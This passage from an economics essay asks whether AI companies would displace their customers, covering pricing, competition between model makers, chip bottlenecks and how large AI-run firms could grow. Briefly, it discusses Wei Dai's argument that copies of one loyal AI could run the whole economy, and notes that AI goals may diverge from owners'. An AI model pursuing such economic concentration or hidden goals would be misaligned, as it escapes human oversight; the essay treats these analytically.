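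The company's shops would also depend on its own models. If a competitor's model later cut the cost of a pair of glasses to $50, independent opticians could switch to it, but the AI company would have to buy from its competitor or keep making glasses for $60. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) weighs the drawback of a firm depending on its own models against the benefit of not paying another firm a licence fee.

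Entering one market can also drive away customers in others. AT&T used to run a telephone network and make telephone equipment, and the regional telephone companies were major buyers of the equipment. By 1995 they were about to compete with AT&T for callers, and had reason to fear that its equipment business would favour its own network. Rey and Tirole use this to explain why AT&T split off the equipment business that year. A company gains from splitting off a business when keeping that business's customers is worth more than any advantage it could get by treating them badly.

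An AI company sells to many industries, so it could lose a lot of business elsewhere by competing with its customers in one of them. When the opticians keep half the saving, the company earns $15 million more by entering their industry than by selling to them. It would lose that gain if dentists and pharmacists, fearing they were next, took $15 million of business to other suppliers.

Owners of shopping centres make a similar choice when they let units to shops instead of running the shops themselves. A landlord who opened a coffee shop would lose the rent on the unit and have to learn a trade with thin margins. Many landlords also charge a percentage of a shop's sales, so they share in its success without running it. Full automation would weaken the analogy, because the AI company might have every skill its customers had. But computing could still be scarce, as floor space is, and the company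 could not sell the computing it used for its own businesses.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcast Invest Like the Best, covered in 龙玥's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman recalled that in early 2025 OpenAI had worried that its revenue would not keep up with the computing it was buying. It started consumer and media businesses partly to make use of its chips, then cut them back sharply when revenue grew faster than expected. These businesses were a fallback in case OpenAI couldn't sell enough AI, so they don't show that it believed using AI pays better.

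### When inventors sell and when they compete

Small technology companies have faced the same choice for decades, usually when they have an invention and another company has the factories. In the 1960s Robert Kearns tried to sell his intermittent windscreen wiper to Ford and Chrysler. The talks failed, and a few years later both companies were making almost identical wipers. *Commercialization strategies for start-ups* (Belleflamme, 2012) uses the case to illustrate the paradox of disclosure, which is that an inventor has to reveal an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen it may no longer need to pay. After years in court, Kearns got $10 million from Ford and $30 million from Chrysler.

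In *The Product Market and the Market for Ideas*, Gans and Stern (2003) reduced the choice to whether existing firms can copy the invention once they know about it and how much those firms' complementary assets add to its value.

| | Existing firms' assets add little | Existing firms' assets add a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **They can copy the invention** | Enter the market quickly, before they notice | Sell only to partners with a reputation for fair dealing |
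| **They cannot copy it** | Enter the market or sell, from a strong position | Sell or license the invention |

AI companies are better placed than Kearns was, because a customer can use a model over the internet without learning how it works. The main exception is distillation, which lets a rival imitate a model using only its answers. Gans and Stern's theory implies that, as long as copying is difficult, an AI company should sell to hospitals, whose buildings and licences it lacks, and may do better to compete with software firms, which have little that it needs. That is roughly the reverse of catboosted's hospital example.

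Some evidence suggests that inventors behave as the theory predicts. *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* (Gans, Hsu and Stern, 2000) studied how more than 100 start-ups brought their inventions to market. The start-ups cooperated with established firms more often when they had strong control of their intellectual property and when the complementary assets would have been relatively expensive to acquire. Backing from venture capitalists, who can help arrange deals, also made cooperation more likely. But these were small companies, and a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars has less reason to be deterred by the cost of assets such as factories.

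### Advantages that shrink when others share them

Abramovitch's case for using AI in-house is based on trading in financial markets. Suppose bitcoin costs 1% more on one exchange than on another, and $100 million of trades a year can exploit the gap. A single trader can make $1 million a year by buying on the cheaper exchange and selling on the other. If a second trader learns of the gap, competition between them might narrow it to 0.5%. They would then make $500,000 a year between them, or $250,000 each. Sharing the discovery therefore costs the first trader three-quarters of the profit and halves the total.

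If AI gave traders this kind of advantage, an AI company that sold it to every trading firm could charge very little, since firms wouldn't pay more than the AI earned them. Abramovitch puts the industry's trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, with as much as $50 billion going to a single firm. Trading needs fewer shops and licences than medicine, and many employees of AI companies used to be traders. AI would best suit strategies that already depend on reading text, such as company earnings reports and news releases.

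The argument is a good reason not to sell a trading model widely. It is a weaker reason for an AI company to trade for itself, because the company could instead sell the model to one trading firm for nearly all it was worth. But the buyer would have to trust that nobody else was getting the same model, which is the problem Hart and Tirole described. Because a trading model loses value as soon as one more firm has it, that problem may be serious enough to favour trading in-house.

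Most businesses are less like trading than Abramovitch's essay might suggest, and Abramovitch accepts that the argument doesn't apply to all of them. A trader profits by knowing something before other people do. Bidders for oil fields or undervalued companies are in much the same position, because a bargain disappears when every bidder can recognise it. Drug discovery is a mixed case. Two companies using the same AI to look for the same molecule are racing for one patent, but they don't compete if one works on asthma and the other on malaria.

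By contrast, if one optician uses AI to make glasses for $60 a pair, a second can do the same, doubling the total saving. Competition may make opticians pass the saving on to customers, but the AI company can prevent this by charging every optician $40 a pair, as long as it has no rival and gives no secret discounts. A similar charge on every bitcoin trade would not restore the 1% price gap. Hospitals, builders and accountants are mostly like opticians in this way, and they have far more customers than trading firms do.

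### Keeping the best model back

An AI company could also sell an older model while using its best one to compete with its customers. AI companies already use new models internally for a time before releasing them, including to help develop the next generation.

Big Technology favours selling the best model when an AI company has a long lead, but suggests the company might withhold it when the lead is narrow. If several companies are level, it thinks each should sell products built on its models. In July 2026, it thought OpenAI and Anthropic had a narrow lead, with perhaps five to seven companies close to the front.

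The opticians' example supports the advice for companies with a long lead, but not the rest of the advice. Suppose other companies sell a weaker AI at cost, and opticians can make glasses for $75 with it, or for $60 with the leader's AI. The leader's AI is then worth $15 a pair to them. Selling it earns the leader $15 million a year, while entering the market earns $10 million after the $5 million in extra costs. A narrower lead reduces the income from both selling and entering the market, so it alone isn't a reason to switch from one to the other. When several companies have equally good AI, their products will make money only if the companies have some other advantage, such as a large number of existing users.

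Withholding a model makes more sense if selling it helps competitors copy it. Suppose the company's lead would last two years if it kept the model to itself but only one year if it sold it. It would then earn $15 million by selling to opticians and $20 million by opening its own chain. Opening the chain would be better if opticians were the only possible customers. But if 100 industries were like this one, the company could earn $1.5 billion in a year by selling to all of them. It would have to enter at least 75 industries to earn as much over two years, and starting even one chain of opticians takes a lot of work.

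Big Technology acknowledges that withholding a model would probably "demolish" the revenue AI companies get from selling access, which is a serious problem for companies about to go public. It would also be risky, because a competitor that released an equally good model a month later would wipe out the advantage and take the customers.

Altman publicly opposes withholding models, as the first section described. On Invest Like the Best, he also said that OpenAI did not want to eat every company and wanted to provide a platform on which others could build. A chief executive whose customers fear competition would say this whether or not it was true. But it fits how Altman expects OpenAI to pay for its models, which is that even a modest profit margin on trillions of dollars of revenue would cover the cost of training. A few businesses run in secret could not earn trillions, so OpenAI would have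 to sell to almost everyone.

### Taking the gain through fees

In the original example, the AI company collects $40 million a year and no optician closes. The shops sell as many glasses as before at the same price. Most of the $40 million is money the shops spent on wages before AI replaced their staff. The AI company earns more this way than it would by taking over the shops.

The fee lets the AI company take the gain from AI, but the owners keep the profit they had before. To take that profit too, the AI company would have to threaten to compete with them. Suppose an optician earns an extra $10 on each pair of glasses because of its good location, and AI adds another $40. The optician could refuse a fee above $40, which would leave it worse off than it was without AI. But if refusing meant that the AI company would open a shop next door and take all its customers, it might pay up to $50.

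An AI company can't collect the full gain by charging for the amount of text a model processes, because the same amount of text may be worth far more to one customer than to another. Outcome-based pricing addresses this by charging customers for results. In the earlier example, where AI saves half the opticians $60 a pair and the other half $20, charging each optician 90% of its savings would bring in $36 million. That is more than the $30 million from the best single fee, and slightly more than the company would earn by entering the market.

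AI companies have begun to try this. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI now lets some major customers pay only when the AI completes a task, such as handling a customer-support request. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, predicted in July 2026 that corporate technology departments would focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months (Chang 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*).

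Paying per completed task mainly moves the risk of failure to the supplier, and the customer can still keep most of the gain. Suppose an AI answers a company's phone calls. If each attempt costs the supplier 50 cents and four in five succeed, the supplier breaks even at about 63 cents per success. Competition can push the price down to that level, however much the customer saves by not employing someone to take the calls.

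An AI company comes closer to extracting a customer's gains when it charges a bonus tied to them. Ode, a venture that Anthropic launched with private-equity backing in July 2026, wants more of its income to come from such bonuses. Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, reports that fewer than 10% of its clients pay them. Most pay a fixed fee for custom software, which they own and may resell without paying Ode a royalty. One client, the software company LogicGate, paid a few million dollars for an agent that cut the time it takes to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer. LogicGate kept that gain and now also sells the agent to other companies.

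Clients can insist on such terms because they have alternatives. Parekh describes OpenAI cutting prices to catch up with Anthropic among large customers. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI - Edition 15* that open-weight models limit what AI companies can charge even if few customers switch to them. If opticians could make glasses for $70 a pair with a free model, they wouldn't pay more than $10 a pair for a model that cut the cost to $60, whether the AI company charged for text or for results.

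Even a supplier with no competitors would have trouble measuring the gains. LogicGate's improvement might come partly from better software elsewhere or easier customers, and the two sides would have good reason to disagree about how much. Hart and Tirole add that a firm that has agreed to share its profit can hide some of it, for example by overpaying for supplies from another company its owners control. A parent company can forbid such a purchase, but an outside supplier may be unable to prove it in court even if it knows about it. An AI company that wanted most of a client's gains but could not trust the client's accounts would therefore have a reason to buy the client.

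## Whether one AI supplier can stay ahead of the others

The fee an AI company can charge depends on what else its customers could buy. Premise 4, that no rival supplier offers comparable AI, would have to stay true for years, because building hospitals or a national chain of opticians takes that long.

### Why equal suppliers earn so little

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand worked out what happens when two firms sell the same thing. Suppose two AI companies offer an identical service that costs each of them $10 a job, and 100 customers each want one job done. If both charge $30, each company gets 50 customers and makes a $1,000 profit. But either could charge $29, win all 100 customers and make $1,900. The other would then charge $28, and the price would keep falling until it reached $10, their marginal cost.

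At $10 a job, neither company recovers anything it spent training its model. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because one would expect a market with only two sellers to be profitable. A small advantage earns only a small profit. If the second company's costs are $12 a job, the first can charge just under $12 and make about $2 on each job.

Most markets are less harsh than this, but Narayanan and Kapur, two researchers at Princeton, argued in *Up the Stack* (July 2026) that AI models meet Bertrand's conditions unusually well. At least three companies make models that perform alike, and customers can see this from hundreds of public benchmarks. The companies' costs are similar because research ideas spread quickly. Each can serve the whole world over the internet, so none has a local monopoly, as a railway might. Customers can also switch easily, using software that sends each request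 to whichever model is best or cheapest.

In Bertrand's model, firms set their prices only once. Real firms compete repeatedly and may learn not to start a price war, as railways and utilities sometimes did. Narayanan and Kapur think such restraint is unlikely in AI because companies with slightly weaker models would undercut the leaders.

They expect competition to squeeze AI companies' profits when progress slows. For now, a company can avoid this for a few months at a time by releasing a better product.

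### What happened to earlier builders of infrastructure

Narayanan and Kapur compare AI with six industries that also needed huge investments before they could sell anything.

| Industry | What happened to the companies that built it |
|---|---|
| Railways | American railways returned about 15% a year up to 1860; many later went bankrupt |
| Electricity | Thin margins |
| Telecoms and fibre | Capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, and about $2 trillion of share value disappeared |
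| Airlines | Typical net margins of 2–4% |
| Cloud computing | Lasting profits, because leaving a provider is costly |
| Chip manufacturing | Lasting profits for TSMC, which has almost no rival in the most advanced chips |

Investors in the infrastructure fared worse than the industries that used it, which did very well. But the two exceptions in the table, cloud computing and chips, are also the two industries closest to AI, so I would give them more weight than the other four. The reason for the low profits is also in dispute. Narayanan and Kapur report that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the low profits of railways, power companies and telephone companies. If he is right, an AI company that escaped regulation might do better than they did.

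After the telecoms bust, newcomers could buy fibre cables cheaply and use them for decades. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) estimates that AI chips stay useful for only one to three years, so a newcomer would get much less from a bankrupt AI company's data centre.

Narayanan and Kapur argue that AI companies could not make up for thin margins by selling far more. They start from an investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s and assume that the industry has to earn it back over five years. At a net margin of 5%, that would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the higher figure is a quarter of what the world now produces.

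This calculation appears to count the investment twice. Net margin is normally what is left after all costs, including each year's share of the price of the chips. A company with a 5% net margin has therefore already recovered that year's share. If chips and buildings made up half of all costs, an investment of $4 trillion spread over five years would require about $1.7 trillion of revenue a year, and $8 trillion would require about $3.4 trillion.

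Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites an even lower estimate from J.P. Morgan, that a 10% return on $5 trillion of investment would require $650 billion a year in revenue. That looks too low if the equipment wears out quickly, since replacing $5 trillion of it every five years would cost $1 trillion a year. Adding that cost gives about $1.7 trillion a year, which is still about ten times the $177 billion a year that companies worldwide were spending on AI in September 2026, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*.

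Narayanan and Kapur think AI companies can escape competition with each other either by becoming a monopoly or by selling something other than access to a model. They think a monopoly is unlikely, so they expect AI companies to move into products and services that customers find hard to leave.

This gives AI companies a motive for entering other markets that is almost the opposite of the one catboosted describes in *The Last Company*, where an AI company competes with its customers because it has a model nobody else has. In Narayanan and Kapur's account, AI companies do so because comparable models are widely available. They can't rely on better AI to beat the firms already in a market, since those firms can buy AI that is just as good.

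### AI that can build its own competitors

If AI could do every job, it could do AI research too. That might make the suppliers more alike.

The software that companies now use to train and run models is surely far from the best possible. Suppose each company sets its AI to improve this software. The companies buy similar chips and train on similar data, so their AIs would be working on nearly the same problem. They may find different solutions that work about equally well. Once the remaining improvements were small, customers would have no reason to prefer one company's AI to another's. The price would then fall to the cost of running the AI, and the companies would make almost no profit from it, even though it was enormously valuable.

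A customer could also use a supplier's AI to build a competing one. Today a newcomer has to hire scarce researchers, but an AI able to do all human work could do the research instead. The supplier could forbid this use or train the AI to refuse, but that would work only if every other supplier did the same and no open-weight model was good enough for the job.

So premise 1 makes premise 4 harder to sustain. But a free research department is of little use to a newcomer that can't get the chips to run experiments. An established company also has records of how millions of people use its products, which it could keep to itself. Competitors would also need time to catch up. Being the only seller of AI that can do any job could be extremely profitable even for six months, though that is not long enough to take over many hospitals.

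### What could protect a leader

A shortage of computing power can keep companies from undercutting each other. In Bertrand's example, each company can serve all 100 customers. Suppose instead that each has enough computing power for only 50. A company that cuts its price from $30 to $29 then can't take on any more customers, so both can keep charging $30. *Ways to think about token pricing* describes such a shortage in mid-2026, but predicts that it will ease as companies bring a trillion dollars or more of data centres into use. In any case, a shortage would protect every company that has chips, including the leader's rivals.

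If competition pushes prices down to the cost of running a model, no company can pay to train the next one. Some companies would then drop out, and the survivors could raise their prices. Something like this happened in chip manufacturing. The cost of a state-of-the-art factory doubled about every four years, and the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from dozens to one.

So far the AI market has become more competitive. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. The number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually keeps that position for only a few months. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, helps explain this because it costs a fraction of what the leader spent on training.

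**Lock-in.** A customer who would lose $5 a job by switching will pay up to $15 when rivals charge $10. Narayanan and Kapur expect switching to become more expensive as AI systems accumulate a firm's documents, habits and unwritten knowledge. A "digital worker" on every team in a company might be almost impossible to replace. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* describes lock-in as the most likely way for today's leaders to keep their customers after better alternatives appear, and compares it with Google's hold on search.

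Customers can anticipate this, though. Before they sign, large firms can insist on the right to take their data elsewhere. Suppliers that expect to earn an extra $5 a job later will also offer discounts to win customers, which gives back part of the gain.

The newsletter Interconnects predicts that AI companies will delay offering their best models to outside developers, partly to prevent distillation (training other models on their outputs) and partly to save computing power for more profitable uses. Customers would then be comparing second-best models and couldn't see how far ahead the leading company really was. *Unit economics vs the singularity* adds that the best model might help its owner build the next one sooner, which could let one company take nearly the whole market.

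### AI that speeds up its own development

This last possibility is the most serious threat to the commodity argument. When one company follows the same path as another but four months behind, the leader's advantage depends on how fast AI improves. If AI capability, measured in some way, doubles every year, the leader is about 26% ahead. If AI speeds up research so much that capability doubles every two months, the same four-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of four, and the follower's product is far worse.

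A leader that kept its models private might also lengthen the four months. But the follower would catch up once the improvements began to run out, as the convergence argument assumes they would. The size of the lead therefore depends on how long the fast period lasts.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the core plan in Anthropic's prospectus is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic warns investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. The warning implies that a rival could achieve it first.

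Evidence from late 2026 conflicts on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and investment. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

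Both statements could be true, though the October one came with measurements. AI might be doing a growing share of the research while the remaining problems get harder, so progress continues at its old pace.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of the work more directly. On eight open-ended research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the choice of experiments limits a laboratory's progress, that progress should soon speed up. If the number of chips is the limit, a 2.3-fold saving still helps, but it helps every company with a comparable model.

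Narayanan and Kapur consider a sudden, decisive lead "highly implausible", and Interconnects calls claims of an unassailable advantage overblown. Both assessments predate these results, so their scepticism deserves somewhat less weight now. But nothing so far indicates that self-improvement has let one company get far ahead of the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have AI doing research, and customers keep moving between them.

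### Shares, lags, prices and margins in late 2026

Anthropic is probably the largest seller of AI models to businesses, though estimates of its lead vary. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies' spending on direct access to models divides as follows.

| Supplier | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

An earlier survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that a16z invests in OpenAI and surveyed only 100 executives. Menlo invests in Anthropic. The two firms also measured slightly different things at different times, so each may have been roughly right.

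Payment records avoid some of these problems. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from American businesses that pay their bills through Ramp. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceX's AI division reached 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), which covers earlier Ramp data, says that firms switch easily as models, prices and data rules change. If Menlo's figures are right, Google's fall from 21% to 9% in a year also suggests that suppliers have little protection from competitors in a large share of this market.

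Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model that reasons before answering. Among the agents that followed, the open model Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six.

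These lags understate the leaders' advantage because the closed companies have released better agents by the time an open model matches the first closed one. Developers can also train models to do well on public benchmarks, which can make open models seem closer to the leaders than they are. Cloutier and colleagues found that the open model Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, yet they still prefer Fable for their own work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also argues that open models probably won't catch up completely.

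Many customers nevertheless find open models good enough. Menlo Ventures says open models' share of American companies' AI use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports from the same study that a million tokens cost an average of $0.13 on open models and about $0.70 on closed ones. That difference is enough to explain the gap between use and spending, since at those prices 19% of use comes to about 4% of spending.

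Prices are falling quickly for everyone. The OECD finds that quality-adjusted prices fell nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, more than halving each year. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a single month in autumn 2026, although that figure also reflects customers moving to cheaper models. A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill, because agents use far more tokens for each task.

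Anthropic has a good deal of revenue left after paying for computing, whereas the leading AI companies would have almost none left if AI models were already a pure commodity. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $11.6 billion and its computing costs as $5.6 billion. In the last quarter of 2025, computing had cost more than the company took in. Its operating margin in the first half of 2026 was 10%, excluding certain items such as pay in shares, and Mowshowitz gives 11% for the third quarter. The $80 billion loss that Anthropic reported for the first half came almost entirely from a rise in the value of notes that convert into its shares.

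OpenAI is in a weaker position. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and describe its losses as enormous.

Anthropic's margins show that many customers will pay much more for the best model, but these customers are unusual. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from firms that use Ramp. Most of that 1% are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services firms. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The median business spends $16.32 per employee a month.

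Premise 4 was therefore false in December 2026. A law firm or hospital that disliked Anthropic's terms could go to OpenAI or Google, or use a slightly older open model for about a fifth of the price. Anthropic's lead let it charge more than its costs, but was too small for it to take most of what its customers gained.

### Who collects the income if models become cheap

Under full automation, owners of capital as a group could receive most of the economy's income. If competition kept AI companies from collecting it, the money would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce.

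Suppose many companies offer equally good models, so customers pay only for computing. Three groups of firms could each use 100 chips. Each chip would save the first group $90,000 a year, the second $50,000 and the third $20,000. Making and running a chip costs $10,000 a year.

| Chips available | Yearly price of a chip | Chip owners gain | Firms using AI gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $50,000 | $6 million | $4 million |
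| More than 300 | $10,000 | Nothing above cost | $13 million |

With 150 chips, the second group gets only half of what it wants and bids the price up to $50,000. With more than 300 chips, chip owners have to compete for customers and the price falls to cost. Companies earn nothing for having developed the model in either case.

Nvidia's results look a lot like the first row. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, about 93% of it from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Anthropic's 11% margin on $16.8 billion comes to about $1.8 billion. Nvidia's profit is about 35 times as large, though the two figures leave out different costs.

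A bottleneck doesn't guarantee profits on that scale. TSMC, which manufactures the most advanced chips and has no real rival, earned $53 billion in the previous year, according to *Ways to think about token pricing*. Nvidia, which designs chips and depends on manufacturers to make them, earned more than that in three months.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that chip supply will remain a bottleneck controlled by a few powerful companies. That seems right for the next few years, because chip factories take a long time to build. It is less certain if AI can do every job, because AI could then also design chips and help build the factories. Nvidia might eventually face the same kind of competition as the companies that make models.

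The shortage would then move to something else. If chips were plentiful but electricity was scarce, data centres would bid up the price of power until someone built more power stations. Land with a good grid connection could stay expensive for longer, since nobody can manufacture more of it. Owners of land and other natural resources earn only a small share of world income today, so that share would have to grow very large before they collected most of the gains.

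The firms that use AI would gain most if none of these inputs stayed scarce. Mobile networks are a fair precedent. Their traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in 20 years, and the industry takes in about $1 trillion a year, but *Ways to think about token pricing* points out that its share prices have stayed roughly flat. Other companies made the money by selling things that people use on their phones. Like the hospitals discussed earlier, firms that use AI would keep their gains only if they faced little competition.

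AI companies can still get a share by owning scarce inputs themselves. Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips. It also has seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and must pay about 70% of that even if it doesn't use the capacity. Where those contracts fix the price, Anthropic will profit if computing becomes scarcer, but will pay more than its rivals if computing becomes cheap.

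## How large a company run by AI could grow

An AI company with a long lead and plenty of chips would still have to manage the businesses it took over. Premise 5 is that one organisation can do this across many industries. Companies run by people usually stop growing well before they reach that scope, for reasons economists have studied for almost a century. Some of those reasons may not apply to a company whose staff are all copies of one AI model.

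### Why one firm does not make everything

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy every piece of work separately on the market. He answered that using the market has costs, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price and make sure the work gets done. A firm avoids those costs by telling an employee what to do, and it grows until managing one more activity costs more than buying it from outside.

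If management cost nothing, firms would have every reason to keep growing. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) quote the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1933 that the chance of monopoly profit encourages "continuous and unlimited expansion". They think the obstacles to such expansion come from human nature and may not hold back AI. Their argument applies better to some obstacles than to others.

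The most obvious difficulty in running a larger company is keeping everyone informed. A team of 10 contains 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 100 contains 4,950. Managers reduce the number of conversations needed by passing messages up and down, but Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that control weakens as a firm adds levels of management, because information gets lost on the way. If every manager supervises ten people and each level passes on 90% of the important information, 73% of it reaches the top of a company with 1,000 workers and three levels of management. In a company with a million workers and six levels, only 53% does.

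Copies of a model should lose much less. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) point out in *Organizing Intelligence* that one copy can give another its complete working files, whereas a person has to summarise. Reading the files would be affordable. An AI chief executive that read 10,000 words a day from each of a million agents would process about 13 billion tokens a day, which would cost about $9,000 at the average price for closed models given earlier. But no current model can consider that much text at once, so the chief executive would still have to rely on summaries.

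Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning also applies to very large firms. Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge is local and scattered among many people, and that market prices let others act on it without collecting it. An AI in every shop could easily report local facts to headquarters, such as that roadworks are keeping customers away this week. Prices would be harder to replace. A car maker can tell from the price of steel how badly other firms need it, but a company that owned every steelmaker and every user of steel would have no outside price to consult. Its customers would still be people with their own interests and no reason to tell it the most they were willing to pay.

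Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore explained how ownership can limit a company's size. No contract can cover every situation, so whoever owns an asset decides what the contract leaves open. A baker who owns a shop keeps the profit from a better loaf. If a chain buys the shop and employs the baker, the chain can keep that profit, and the baker has less reason to spend evenings on new recipes.

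An AI baker would not need a share of the profit to work in the evenings. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, while developers can in principle design an AI's goals so that it doesn't shirk. But they also compare training an AI to writing a contract. Developers cannot specify everything they want, so they can't be sure what the AI is trying to achieve. The employees of a company staffed by copies of one AI might never quarrel with each other, but they might all want something slightly different from what the owners want.

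### The case for one enormous company

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI able to do any intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) would remove most of what keeps companies small. Large companies already benefit from spreading fixed costs over more sales, and two monopolies that merge can stop adding markups to each other's prices, as in the earlier example of the AI company that bought an optician. In human companies, the cost of coordinating staff eventually outweighs these advantages because it grows faster than the number of people.

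The company Dai described would employ only AI systems loyal to its chief executive, so it would avoid nearly all the costs of people wanting different things, such as monitoring staff and bargaining between departments. Considering only efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control the whole economy, and thought some governments might nationalise their industries to achieve this.

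In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called the argument compelling but raised a different problem. In Shah's experience, large companies' plans were too big and complicated for employees to understand easily, even when the employees shared the company's aims. Loyal copies would have the same difficulty. Dai replied that the company could run each division as if it were a separate firm, and its chief executive could intervene only when divisions could gain by working together. The economist Robin Hanson had described this arrangement. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting interests are the larger problem.

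Hanson's arrangement makes it easy to own businesses in many industries. Berkshire Hathaway already owns insurers, a railway and a sweet maker, and largely leaves their managers alone. But divisions that rarely work together gain little from having the same owner. Premise 5 is therefore nearly true in the weak sense that one company can own many kinds of business, but owning them gives it no advantage over a specialised rival using equally good AI.

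Hadfield and Koh suggest two reasons why a larger AI company might perform better. It can use data from its agents' work to improve every copy at once, whereas a human employee's experience mainly helps that employee. The company with the most customers would then learn fastest. Skills may also carry over between industries, so that an AI trained to schedule operating theatres is already good at scheduling aircraft maintenance. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which a few large firms active in many industries suddenly replace many specialised ones, once different markets need similar skills and keeping many skills in one firm becomes cheap.

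That is the closest economic theory comes to premise 5. Even then, several large companies would remain, and they might compete hard with one another. Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power.

Using copies of one model everywhere also creates a risk that a varied human workforce doesn't. Suppose 1,000 independent clinics each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a new drug guideline. On average, one gets it wrong. If a single model with the same error rate runs all 1,000 clinics, the average is still one, but either all of them make the mistake or none do. Hadfield and Koh cite the 2010 "Flash Crash" as a warning. Automated trading probably worsened that fall, which wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. A company that ran hospitals, banks and airlines on one model could face lawsuits in every industry over the same fault.

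### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, is the most detailed model of how large AI-run firms would become. It separates competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. Imas and colleagues begin with an example in which output per worker is:

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

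L is the firm's competence, m is the number of workers and y is their average coordination. The middle part is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last part combines what workers gain from their colleagues' work with the attention those colleagues take up. If y is below 1, the lost attention eventually outweighs the gains, and output per worker falls as the firm keeps growing.

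Output per worker is highest when the firm has this many workers:

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

The best size is six workers when y is 0.75, between 16 and 17 when y is 0.9, and 174 when y is 0.99. Competence doesn't affect the best size, because doubling everyone's competence doubles output per worker at every size. Once y passes 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues call AI beyond this threshold "supercooperative".

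The table gives output per worker for firms with a competence of 1.

| Workers | y = 0.75 | y = 0.99 | y = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 2.38 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 2.76 | 4.40 | 4.94 |
| 174 | 1.57 | 5.41 | 7.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 5.01 | 11.48 |

An AI company with a better model than its rivals might grow enormous even before its AI became supercooperative. At a coordination of 0.99, a firm with a million workers produces only 7% less per worker than one of the best size, so it could still undercut its rivals if its model were 10% more competent than theirs. But at 0.75, no plausible lead would make up for the output per worker lost by being so large.

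### How a team of people can beat more capable AI

In the example, six coders each score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six writers score the reverse. A project needs both skills, so competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which stays low if either score is low. A coder alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is also 5.

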